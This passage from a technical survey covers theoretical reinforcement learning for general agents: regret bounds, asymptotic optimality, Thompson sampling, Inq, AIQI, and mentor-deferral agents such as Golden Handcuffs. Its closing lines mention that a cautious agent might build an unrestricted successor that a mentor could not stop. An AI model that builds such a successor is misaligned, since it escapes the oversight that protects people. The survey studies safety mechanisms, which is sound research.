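With 10 states, 2 actions, a span of 5 and a million steps, this bound is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the process also had a remote state that took 500 steps to reach and gave no advantage, the diameter would rise to 500, while the span could remain 5. A bound based on the span would then hardly change, but one proportional to the diameter would become a hundred times larger.

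These results are for algorithms that build a model of the transitions. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that model-free algorithms, which learn the values of actions directly, still had significantly weaker guarantees when the agent never restarts. For environments that restart at fixed intervals, the best worst-case regret is again √(*HSAT*), according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where *H* is now the number of steps between restarts.

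### Turning histories into states

All the bounds for Markov decision processes depend on the agent returning to the same state, which a general agent never does. State aggregation is an attempt to restore this repetition by treating many histories as one state. Suppose the next percept depends only on the latest action and the last two observations, each of which is 0 or 1. A function that keeps only those two observations maps every history to one of four states, and the agent can then count transitions as usual.

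The agent usually does not know which function is suitable, so it has to choose from a class of them. For a finite set of functions, each with finitely many states, Sunehag and Hutter show that the resulting class of environments is compact, so MERL's bound applies, but the number of balls can be very large. They expect that a better analysis would give bounds proportional to the largest number of states, because the agent again learns about many environments from one transition.

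Regret bounds for this setting exist. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* cites a 2013 result by Nguyen and colleagues that allows an infinite class of functions, as long as the functions can be listed. The regret is of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, up to logarithmic factors, compared with √*T* when the states are known. Over a trillion steps, *T*<sup>2/3</sup> is 100 million and √*T* is one million.

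The result requires that some function in the class turns the true environment into a finite-state Markov decision process that is weakly communicating. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. HeavenHell is not weakly communicating.

The environments with late unlocking satisfy it. A function that counts steps up to *k* turns ν<sub>*k*</sub> into a finite process, in which the agent passes through each early state once and then stays in the last one. Sublinear regret is therefore possible for these environments, even though a finite limit on errors is not. The agent can keep testing the second action forever, as long as it does so less and less often.

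## Convergence without a rate

Guarantees that hold only in the limit apply to much larger classes of environments than sample-complexity bounds do. Some cover all computable environments, but they don't specify how many steps the agent needs.

### Hutter's relative theorem

The broadest positive result about Bayes-optimal agents comes from Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. Hutter called a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. He proved that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, the Bayes-optimal agent for that class is too. He assumed only that the class is finite or countable and that every environment in it has a positive weight.

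The proof uses the bound *g*/*w*, where *g* is some policy's gap averaged over the class and *w* is the weight of the true environment. For AIXI this bound was useless because *g* did not shrink. Here *g* goes to zero as the agent's lifetime *m* grows, while *w* stays fixed, so *g*/*w* also goes to zero. In an infinite class, there may be no upper limit on how long this policy needs across environments. But a finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight, and once the policy does well in those, the rest can add very little to *g*. The weights do not determine how long this takes, so the theorem gives no rate for infinite classes.

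For a finite class, a rate proved for a simple policy can carry over to the Bayes-optimal agent. Hutter's example is the class of communicating Markov decision processes. The simple policy acts at random for the first *m*<sup>2/3</sup> steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for its estimates. With a lifetime *m* of a million steps, it explores for 10,000 steps, 1 percent of the total, and its estimates are off by about 1 percent. Its average loss is therefore of order *m*<sup>−1/3</sup>. The Bayes-optimal agent's loss is at most 1/*w* times as large. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is 10 percent if *w* is one tenth. If *w* is 2<sup>−20</sup>, the lifetime must reach about 10<sup>24</sup> steps before the bound falls to 1 percent.

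The theorem is consistent with the two-armed bandit example, in which a Bayes-optimal agent never tries the better arm, because that agent discounted its rewards with γ = 0.9, whereas this version of the theorem concerns agents that maximize their total reward over *m* steps. If such an agent gives the lucky case a probability of 10 percent, it expects a total of 0.1*m* + 0.9 × 0.6(*m* − 1) from trying the right arm first and 0.6*m* from always pulling the left arm. The first total is larger when *m* is at least 14.

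Hutter also proved a discounted version. For communicating processes, it requires an effective horizon that grows without limit, which excludes geometric discounting. The other policy must also do well after any sequence of earlier actions, however bad. No policy can do this in every computable environment, as HeavenHell shows, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI's environment class.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

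The relative theorem does not establish which classes have a self-optimizing policy. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2006) gives a sufficient condition, value-stability, that does not mention states. It can be illustrated with two people in the same environment. One acts optimally from the start, while the other takes *k* arbitrary actions before realizing how the environment works. The environment is value-stable if the second person can catch up with the first, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than *k*.

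More precisely, the latecomer's reward over the next *n* steps may fall short of the first person's by at most *d*(*k*) + ε*n*, where *d*(*k*)/*k* goes to zero as *k* grows. The probability of a larger shortfall must shrink quickly enough with *n* that its sum over all *n* is finite, and the same bounds must hold whatever has happened before.

Every communicating Markov decision process with finitely many states is value-stable, but so are some environments that can't be described with finitely many states. In one example, the agent faces an infinite row of slot-machine arms. It can pull the current arm, move up by one, or return to the first. An optimal policy can move up slowly enough that by step *k* it has reached at most arm √*k*. After a million wasted steps, an informed agent therefore needs only about a thousand moves to catch up.

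Ryabko and Hutter proved that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. Their policy takes one environment as its working hypothesis and compares it with another whose optimal average reward is higher. It alternates between the optimal policies for the two, each time trying to get closer to the corresponding optimal average. If the true environment is in the class, the data eventually rule out one of the two, and the policy replaces it. The policy never stops exploring, but it spends a shrinking share of its time on it.

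Recovery that loses reward in proportion to *k* would not be enough. In Ryabko and Hutter's counterexample, action *a* always gives a reward of 1. Action *b* gives 0, but in some environments it starts to give 2 once the agent has taken *b* more times in a row than it has ever taken *a*. An agent that must find this reward wherever it exists has to keep trying *b* in such long runs. In the environment where *b* always gives 0, at least half the agent's steps up to the end of each run have given no reward, so its average reward repeatedly falls to 1/2 or below. Always choosing *a* would have given an average of 1.

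### Strong, weak and in-mean optimality

Asymptotic optimality covers environments with traps as well, because it measures the agent's gap in value only from the history it has reached. That gap can go to zero in several ways:

- **Strong:** with probability 1, the gap itself goes to zero.
- **Weak:** with probability 1, the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero.
- **In mean:** the expected gap at step *t* goes to zero as *t* grows.

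Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. The differences appear even in a two-armed bandit where the right arm gives a reward of 1, the left arm gives 0.6, and γ = 0.9.

| When the agent pulls the left arm | Strong | Weak | In mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no | yes | no |
| At step *t* with probability 1/*t* | yes | yes | yes |
| Twice in a row, starting at step *t* with probability 1/*t* | no | yes | yes |

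The second agent is strongly optimal even though it pulls the left arm infinitely often. Value is an average over the agent's own future coin tosses, so a small chance of a bad pull lowers it only slightly, by at most 0.4/*t* here. The third agent is not strongly optimal because a first bad pull makes a second one certain. The gap in value is then at least 0.04, and this happens infinitely often.

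Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. To be strongly optimal in environments where exploration gains nothing, such a policy must eventually stop making long tests, so it misses the reward in environments where long tests become worthwhile only later.

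The weak form is possible under geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent lists all deterministic computable environments and follows the optimal policy for the first one that fits its history. At step *t* it also has a 1/*t* chance of starting a burst of about ln *t* random actions. In the first million steps, the bursts take up about a hundred steps on average.

If the agent's current environment leads to poor actions, the proof relies on a burst eventually matching the true optimal policy by chance for a whole horizon, which rules out the wrong environment. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the burst has to match 37 actions in a row, which happens about once in 137 billion sufficiently long bursts. The agent starts only about ln *n* bursts in *n* steps, so waiting for 137 billion of them would take a number of steps with about 60 billion digits.

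Even weak optimality can be impossible for a more far-sighted agent. Lattimore and Hutter consider the weights 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), for which the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. A safe action gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 1/4, but may start to give 1 after the agent has chosen it from some step *t* to step 2*t*. If the agent makes such attempts infinitely often in the environment where the second action never gives more than 1/4, its average gap from optimal repeatedly exceeds 1/64. If it stops making them, it eventually stays at least 1/8 below optimal in an environment where a long enough attempt would raise the reward to 1.

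### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, explores by acting on a randomly chosen hypothesis. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* adapts it to any countable class of environments, including the class of all computable environments. In each round, the agent picks an environment at random, with probability given by the environment's current weight, and follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon.

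In the bandit, an agent that assigns the lucky case a probability of 10 percent picks it in one round out of ten on average. Its first pull of the right arm then shows which case is true. With γ = 0.9 and a horizon of 44 steps, the agent wastes nine rounds on average before that pull and loses about 158 units of reward. The Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior and discount loses 0.4 units per step forever.

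Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. The proof starts from the fact that, with probability 1, the weight of the true environment μ does not go to zero, so the agent always has some chance of picking μ and following its optimal policy. The agent's predictions about its own future also converge to the truth, as they do for any Bayesian agent. An environment ρ that keeps its weight must then assign nearly the same probabilities as μ to the results of the agent's behaviour.

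That behaviour is a random mix of policies, and it includes the optimal policies for both μ and ρ. If the two environments disagreed much about either policy, they would also disagree noticeably about the mix. Both policies must therefore have nearly the same value in μ as in ρ. Writing π<sub>μ</sub> and π<sub>ρ</sub> for the two policies,

$$V^{\pi_\mu}_{\mu}\;\approx\;V^{\pi_\mu}_{\rho}\;\le\;V^{\pi_\rho}_{\rho}\;\approx\;V^{\pi_\rho}_{\mu}.$$

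The middle step holds because π<sub>ρ</sub> is the best policy for ρ. The agent's policy is almost optimal in the true environment, even though the agent may have picked a different one.

Each approximation eventually becomes accurate, but the proof doesn't bound how long this takes. The time depends on *w*, the smallest weight that the relevant environments ever reach, which is positive but has no known lower bound. A disagreement about one policy may also shrink to *w*² times its size in the mixture, because the agent may have to pick the same environment in two successive rounds. If *w* is one millionth, the prediction errors must be well below 10<sup>−12</sup>.

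The prior can also cause delays. AIXI's class can include the universal mixture itself as a candidate environment. If the mixture has a prior weight of 99.9 percent, Thompson sampling follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 999 rounds out of 1,000.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it follows one plan for a whole horizon, like the third agent in the table. It can also explore when exploring loses more reward than it gains. Suppose one arm gives 0.99, one of 1,000 other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 1,000 steps, always pulling the first arm has a regret of 10. Thompson sampling tries the other arms until it finds the one that gives 1, and has a regret of about 500.

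### From value to regret

A small gap in value limits regret only if the agent can undo its earlier mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* therefore assumes recoverability. An agent that follows the worst possible policy until step *t* and then acts optimally may have a lower expected value from that point on than an agent that has acted optimally from the start. In a recoverable environment, this difference goes to zero as *t* grows.

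The regret theorem applies to any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, not only to Thompson sampling. If the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time, the agent's regret is sublinear. Slightly simplified, the proof's bound on the regret after *m* steps is

$$t_0+\varepsilon m+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H_m(\varepsilon),$$

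where *H<sub>m</sub>*(ε) is the effective horizon at step *m* and *t*<sub>0</sub> is a step after which the agent's expected discounted loss stays below ε. For ε = 0.01, a million steps and a horizon of 9,200 steps, the last two terms add up to about 19,400. The first term is the problem, because the theorem guarantees that *t*<sub>0</sub> exists but not that it is less than a million, or less than any other number.

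### How far ahead to look

The horizon affects what an agent can recover from and what it can test without losing too much value. The table compares three discounts at step one million, with ε = 0.01. The third column gives the share of its value that an agent loses if it must first spend 100 steps without reward getting back to a good state.

| Weight of step *k* | Effective horizon | Loss from a 100-step detour | Consequence |
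|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99<sup>*k*</sup> | 459 | 63% | weak optimality is possible, but few environments are recoverable |
| *e*<sup>−√*k*</sup>/√*k* | about 9,200 | 5% | Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in weakly communicating processes |
| 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) | 99 million | 0.01% | no deterministic policy is weakly optimal |

Under geometric discounting, the detour causes as large a loss at step one billion as at step one. The loss would go to zero only if the environment allowed ever faster recovery, so even most communicating processes aren't recoverable. Under the second discount, the loss falls to 0.5 percent by step 100 million. Under the third, the loss is smaller still, but a single test can take up a fixed share of the agent's life so far.

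Without a discount, Hutter's worker, who earns *s*² days off by working *s* days in a row, never takes them. With γ = 0.99, the worker does best by repeatedly working 11 days and taking 121 off. Even the most far-sighted worker in the table takes a holiday, because after nine days of work, a holiday that starts immediately covers 89 percent of the remaining weight, while one that starts a day later covers 82 percent.

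The worker fails despite having good policies available. A worker who earns 1 day off, then 4, then 9 and so on has spent 98.5 percent of the time on holiday after 100 cycles, and this share approaches 100 percent. The failure comes from maximizing future reward with no time limit. Hutter's relative theorem avoids it by fixing the lifetime *m* in advance or by discounting.

### Inq

Until 2019, it was not known whether any agent could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Exploring at random with a fading probability is not enough. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* will explore infinitely often, but some options might be available only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps add up to 1, so on average the agent would try such an option only once.

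Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solved the problem with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq usually takes the Bayes-optimal action. It also considers "expeditions", plans of *m* steps that it expects to change its posterior weights as much as possible. It takes the next step of a given expedition with probability

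$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\cdot\text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where η is a constant. In the bandit with a 10 percent chance of the lucky case, one pull of the right arm settles the question. The expected information gain is about 0.33 in natural units, so with η = 1 Inq explores with a probability of at least 33 percent on its first step. After one pull of the right arm, nothing remains to learn, and it stops exploring.

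The proof requires a prior with finite entropy, which Cohen and colleagues get by making the weights fall slightly faster than 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. The total information that Inq can expect to gain is then finite, so its exploration probability goes to zero. Since that probability depends on how much Inq could still learn, the information it can expect from any expedition must eventually become almost zero. Inq then accurately predicts the results of every plan within its horizon, including plans it does not follow, so the Bayes-optimal action is close to the truly optimal one.

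Inq avoids the weakness of Thompson sampling by deciding at each step whether to continue an expedition, so its value doesn't drop sharply when one begins. Deciding at each step also makes long expeditions extremely rare. To complete a ten-step expedition, Inq must choose to continue ten times, each time with a probability of at most 1/1,100. That happens at most about once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts.

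The theorem also assumes that the horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would fail with an unbounded horizon, because how far ahead it has to predict might grow faster than it can learn. They also tentatively suspect that no agent could succeed in that case.

In tests on small grid worlds where one cell gave a reward 75 percent of the time, an approximation of Inq that planned six steps ahead did about as well as Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid. It did better on a 20 × 20 grid, probably because Thompson sampling often picked a model in which the reward was too far away to plan for, and then moved at random.

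### Self-AIXI and AIQI

Two later agents replace long-range planning with predictions of their own behaviour. Catt, Grau and colleagues (2023) proved that the first, Self-AIXI, converges to AIXI and shares its self-optimizing property. Self-AIXI also shares AIXI's limits, since it may stop exploring as its behaviour becomes more like AIXI's.

The proof needs a grain of truth, which reflective oracles can supply, and other assumptions that Kim and Lee (2026, *A Model-Free Universal AI*) regard as unjustified. They remove these other assumptions by having Self-AIXI take a random action on a small, fixed fraction of steps. The modified agent's gap eventually stays below some ε that depends on how often the agent explores, but it does not go to zero.

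Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, goes further by using universal induction to predict how much discounted reward will follow a given action, without modeling the environment at all. Because the agent learns the actual return only many steps later, AIQI divides its time steps among several predictors. Each one forecasts returns at regular intervals, which are long enough for the previous return to be known before the next forecast.

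For any ε > 0, one can choose AIQI's settings so that, with probability 1, its gap eventually stays below ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to round returns to thousandths, add up rewards over 66 steps, use 104 predictors and act at random once every 1,000 steps. The main assumption is again a grain of truth, which here means that the predictors' hypotheses must include the correct forecast of AIQI's own returns. That forecast depends on how AIQI behaves.

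The proof shows that AIQI learns the value of each action, given its own later behaviour. Changing a single action and then following AIQI therefore gains little, and Kim and Lee chain this result over 39 steps to compare AIQI with the optimal policy. But AIQI follows other plans only through its rare random actions, so its forecasts along those plans can be much less accurate than its overall forecasts. With the settings above and two actions, the proof guarantees a gap below 0.1 only once the overall error in probability has fallen to about 5 × 10<sup>−130</sup>, and it does not bound how long that takes.

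AIQI also lacks the property in Hutter's relative theorem. If it learns from a history that another policy produced, it may estimate the value of each action as if that policy will continue, and so choose badly.

### Trying everything, including what is fatal

All these agents may explore dangerous actions. With two actions and the settings above, AIQI takes even an action that it correctly rates as fatal, on average after about 2,000 steps.

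More careful exploration does not remove the danger. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and colleagues proved that a strongly optimal agent must try every computable plan in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. With probability 1, it follows each plan from each such situation infinitely often, for any given number of steps.

The proof constructs a second environment that behaves like the true one until the agent has carried out the plan, say, a thousand times, and then gives the maximum reward at every step. An agent that stops after 999 attempts would never find this out. Since the second environment is computable, a strongly optimal agent has to allow for it. The argument assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum; otherwise, the agent would have nothing better to look for. Cohen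 and colleagues add that the existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

Suppose a plan has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. After 500 attempts, the chance that the agent still exists is below 1 percent, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid this only if the opportunity disappears. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it can no longer recognize and use any opportunity to destroy itself. They argue that incapacitation would be a great loss of ability for an agent acting in the real world, since even a pen gives a person the means to do serious harm. For weakly optimal agents, they proved a slightly weaker result, in which such opportunities may remain but must become rare.

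Asymptotic optimality thus puts an agent in the same danger as sublinear regret, which is a much stricter requirement. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would make it possible to fly. An asymptotically optimal agent would have jumped, but the child thought flying unlikely and never tried it, despite worrying about perhaps missing something wonderful for a whole lifetime.

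## Finite-time bounds relative to a mentor

In general environments, no agent can be guaranteed to come close to the best policy within a known number of steps. Comparing the agent with a mentor instead makes a numerical bound possible. The mentor is a trusted policy, such as a human operator, to which the agent can hand over control. The agent then doesn't have to find rewards that the mentor would miss, and it can learn what the mentor achieves by watching it act. An agent could trivially match the mentor by always leaving it in control, so a useful theorem also has to limit how often the agent relies on the mentor.

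*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) showed that an agent can catch up with a mentor while its requests for help die out, but not how long this takes. At the time, Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bound for agents in general environments, apart from bounds on the error in predicting the results of the agent's own behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gave a finite performance bound for any countable class of environments, including the class of all computable ones.

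### How the Golden Handcuffs agent works

Like AIXI, the agent normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy for its mixture ξ, but its mixture also includes environments that give a reward of −*L*, where *L* is a number the designer chooses, such as 10. True rewards are between 0 and 1. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain from an unfamiliar action and, as far as it can tell, a lot to lose.

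Two rules give control to a mentor:

1. At step *t*, with probability *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>, the agent picks one of its mentors at random and lets that mentor act for ln *t*/(6(1 − γ)) steps.
2. Whenever the agent's expected value under its own mixture is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.

With γ = 0.9, the first rule has a 10 percent chance of applying at step 1,000, and if it applies, it hands over control for about 12 steps. At step one million, the chance is 1 percent and the hand-over lasts 23 steps. These hand-overs take up at most about 5 percent of the first billion steps and 0.7 percent of the first trillion.

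The second rule applies when the agent sees a serious risk of the large negative reward. If *L* is 10 and the agent otherwise expects the maximum reward, an 18 percent chance of receiving −10 forever is enough. Since no true reward is ever negative, experience steadily weakens such fears. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which this rule applies, over an infinite life, is at most

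$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1w ,$$

where *w* is the prior weight of the true environment. For *L* = 10, γ = 0.9 and an environment with a complexity of 100 bits, this is about 6,900 steps.

### The bound

Let *s<sub>t</sub>* be the agent's shortfall at step *t*, meaning how far its value is below that of whichever mentor would do best from that point. Both values refer to the true environment and start from the history that the agent has reached. If the agent does at least as well as every mentor, the shortfall is zero. Ebtekar and Cohen state the following bound on the expected total of the squared shortfalls over the first *T* steps:

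$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t^2\Big]\;\le\;&\tfrac14\,G\,T^{2/3}\ln T+12\,R^2G^2\,T^{1/3}+8\,L\,R^2G^3\ln\tfrac1w\\&+4\Big(\frac{R+1}{p}\Big)^2T^{2/3}\ln\tfrac1w+6\,R^2\,T^{2/3}.\end{aligned}$$

Here *R* = *L* + 1 is the width of the range of rewards the agent considers possible, *G* = 1/(1 − γ) grows with its horizon, and *p* is the smallest probability with which the agent picks any mentor in the comparison, so *p* = 1 if there is only one. The first term covers the steps under a mentor's control, which the proof counts as complete losses. The second covers interruptions to the agent's plans by random hand-overs, and the third covers interruptions by the safety rule. The fourth covers the agent's errors about what the mentors would achieve, and the fifth covers rewards that would arrive after a hand-over has ended.

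For a universal mixture, ln(1/*w*) is about 0.69 times the environment's complexity *K*(μ), as in Solomonoff's bound. The bound on the total squared shortfall therefore grows linearly with *K*(μ), whereas the bounds for agents that have to search grow exponentially.

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing the time under mentors' control against the term for errors about the mentors. If the probability of a hand-over fell like *t*<sup>−*a*</sup>, the time under mentors' control would grow roughly like *T*<sup>1−*a*</sup>, and the error term would grow like *T*<sup>2*a*</sup>. The two grow at the same rate, *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, when *a* is 1/3.

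As with Solomonoff's bound, a bound on the sum of squared shortfalls also limits the number of bad steps. The expected number of steps with a shortfall of at least 0.1 is at most 100 times the bound. The sum of the shortfalls themselves may grow faster than *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, but no faster than about *T*<sup>5/6</sup>, so the average shortfall still goes to zero.

### How the agent gets past the earlier obstacles

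The agent does not need to search blindly, because its performance is measured against a mentor's. Suppose an OnlyOne environment gives reward only for the correct 20-bit code. If a mentor knows the code, the agent sees it the first time it hands control to that mentor and can then repeat it, whereas a search would take about 524,000 attempts on average. If no mentor knows the code, every mentor has a value of zero, so the agent does no worse than any of them.

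Handing control to the mentor at random times corrects a bad prior. If a dogmatic prior keeps the agent away from the better arm of a bandit by predicting a bad outcome, a mentor that pulls this arm shows that the prediction is false.

The proof quantifies this using the agent's predictions about its own future. The agent may hand control to the mentor at any step, so its future includes the mentor's actions with some probability. If that probability is 1 percent, an error about the mentor's results produces an error at least 1 percent as large in the agent's predictions about its own future. The convergence theorem limits the total squared error of these predictions, so it also limits the errors about the mentor. Hutter's uniform condition assumed a similar link between errors about the actions an agent takes and errors about the alternatives. Here the hand-overs create the link, but only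 for actions that a mentor would take.

The performance theorem does not guarantee that the agent avoids traps, because once the agent is in a trap it cannot escape, a mentor would do no better from there. The agent is protected instead because it leaves deliberate exploration to the mentors and does not aim for asymptotic optimality, which would force it to try everything.

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem shows that if a program of *K*(*E*) bits can recognize an event *E*, and *L* is at least 2<sup>*K*(*E*)+*C*</sup>, where *C* is a constant, then the agent never causes *E* until a mentor has done so. This holds because the mixture gives enough weight to environments where the first occurrence of *E* brings a reward of −*L* forever, and no history without *E* can rule out those environments.

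### When the bound becomes informative

Take one mentor, *L* = 10, γ = 0.9 and a 100-bit environment, so that ln(1/*w*) is 69.3. The bound is then

$$2.5\,T^{2/3}\ln T+145{,}200\,T^{1/3}+6.7\times10^{8}+39{,}925\,T^{2/3}+726\,T^{2/3}.$$

The shortfall is never more than 1, so the total cannot exceed *T* even for an agent that learns nothing. The formula falls below *T* only after about 6.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> steps, or about two years at a million steps per second. At that point, the fourth term makes up 98 percent of the formula's value. The formula guarantees an average squared shortfall below 0.01 only after about a million times as many steps.

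Repairing one step of the printed proof makes these numbers worse. The proof assumes that ln(1/*w*) limits the total squared error of the agent's predictions about its entire future, but the convergence theorem gives this limit only for predictions of the next percept. Suppose two environments have a weight of one half each and first differ at step 1,000. Until then, the agent's prediction about the whole future is off by one half at every step, so the squared errors add up to about 250, although ln(1/*w*) is 0.69.

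The proof can use predictions that extend no further than the length of a hand-over. This multiplies the fourth term by about half that length and slightly increases the fifth. The main conclusion still holds because the bound is still of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup> times a logarithm, but in the example the bound becomes informative only after about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> steps.

The table shows how the number of steps depends on the setting. Unless otherwise noted, there is one mentor and *L* is 10.

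| Setting | Steps needed, printed constants | Steps needed, after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 20-bit environment | 7 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 100-bit environment | 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 1,000-bit environment | 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 100 bits, ten equally likely mentors | 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 100 bits, *L* = 2<sup>20</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>43</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>49</sup> |

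All these figures are far above the four billion steps Hutter had in mind, but they grow slowly with complexity, roughly as its cube. For 2<sup>100</sup> candidate environments, MERL's proved bound was 2 × 10<sup>46</sup> steps, although MERL has to match the best policy rather than a mentor.

The last row shows that a stronger safety guarantee delays the performance bound. With *L* = 10, the safety theorem covers only events for which *K*(*E*) + *C* is at most about 3 bits, which is very little. Covering events up to 20 bits requires an *L* of about a million, and the time before the performance bound becomes informative grows like the sixth power of *L*. That time therefore still grows exponentially with complexity, but with the complexity of the disaster to avoid rather than that of the whole environment.

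### Pessimism without a rate

Cohen and Hutter instead make their agent cautious by having it plan for the worst case. At each step, it takes the most probable environments that together cover a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95 percent, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the modelled mentor's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

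With probability 1, the agent's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The agent can do better than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time.

Ebtekar and Cohen explain why a rate was hard to prove. An agent may need to become confident that no future reward will ever be negative, and with a universal prior this confidence can grow more slowly than any computable function. Confidence about the near future is easier to bound. The probabilities that the agent assigns, at each step, to a negative or missing reward *s* steps later sum to at most *s* ln(1/*w*) on average. Because of discounting, the near future also accounts for most of the agent's value.

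The newer safety theorem is also stronger. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the bound on the probability that the agent causes a new event is proportional to (1 − β)/*w*. For a 100-bit environment, β must be within about 10<sup>−30</sup> of 1, and even closer for complicated events. They suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment already has a large weight when the agent takes over.

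### Bounds that count the damage from traps

Two other results account for the reward an agent loses by entering a trap, but they apply to narrower classes of environments. In delegative reinforcement learning, which Kosoy introduced in 2019, the agent knows that its environment is one of *N* Markov decision processes with finitely many states. The mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, never enters a trap and takes the optimal action with at least some small probability in every state.

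The agent periodically picks one of the candidates at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows that candidate's optimal policy. It drops candidates whose probability becomes very low. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining candidate implies that the mentor might take the same action. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it lets the mentor act and learns from both the mentor's choice and the result.

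In the two-environment trap, one action is safe and the other fatal, but the agent does not know which. It needs to delegate to the mentor only once. The mentor never takes the fatal action, so its choice reveals the safe one.

Kosoy compares the agent with the optimal policy from the start, so a mistake that ruins all later reward counts in full. The mentor can be mediocre. If it takes the optimal action only 1 percent of the time, the agent can still become nearly optimal. With value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of order

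$$N^{3/2}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

leaving out a logarithm and factors for the number of actions, the mentor's skill and the cost of recoverable mistakes. A horizon 10,000 times longer reduces this tenfold. But the bound says nothing unless 1/(1 − γ), which measures the horizon, exceeds roughly *N*<sup>6</sup>. For ten candidates that is a million steps, and for 2<sup>100</sup> candidates it is more than 10<sup>180</sup>.

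Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states but assume that the agent can measure how similar they are. They also assume local generalization, meaning that what the mentor does in one state works almost as well in nearby states. The agent learns to predict the mentor's actions. Before taking an action, it compares its current state with the states in which the mentor took that action on earlier requests prompted by this check. If none is close enough, the agent asks for help.

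They measure regret by running the mentor separately from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the regret over *T* steps is *T* − 1. A single harmful departure from the mentor's behaviour can therefore lose about *T* units of reward, so sublinear regret requires the total expected damage from such departures to go to zero as *T* grows. Plaut and colleagues achieve this by making the agent's standard of similarity stricter for longer lifetimes. The regret and the number of requests for help are then both of order

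$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

ignoring logarithms and constants, where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Over a trillion steps, this is 0.1 percent of *T* for one dimension but 28 percent for ten.

| Result | Environments | Standard | Counts damage from traps? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | any countable class | mentor | no | shortfall goes to zero, no rate |
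| Ebtekar and Cohen | any countable class | best of several mentors | no | total squared shortfall of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup> ln *T* |
| Kosoy | *N* finite Markov decision processes | optimal policy | yes | scaled regret of order *N*<sup>3/2</sup>(1 − γ)<sup>1/4</sup> |
| Plaut and colleagues | Markov decision processes with a measure of similarity | mentor | yes | regret of order *T*<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup> |

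Neither of the last two results extends to AIXI's full class. Kosoy's bound grows without limit as *N* increases, and the other result needs a measure of similarity between histories, for which there is no obvious universal choice. Ebtekar and Cohen's result needs neither a finite class nor a similarity measure, but its performance bound doesn't account for the damage from traps.

### Where a competent mentor comes from

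All four results assume that someone already knows how to act acceptably. This is plausible for a surgeon supervising a robot, but less so for a task nobody has mastered. The mentor must also cope with situations the agent has created. For example, a normally safe driver may crash after taking over a car that is already skidding.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this problem and two others. Their agent's caution applies to good events as well as bad ones, so it can prevent achievements beyond the mentors. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

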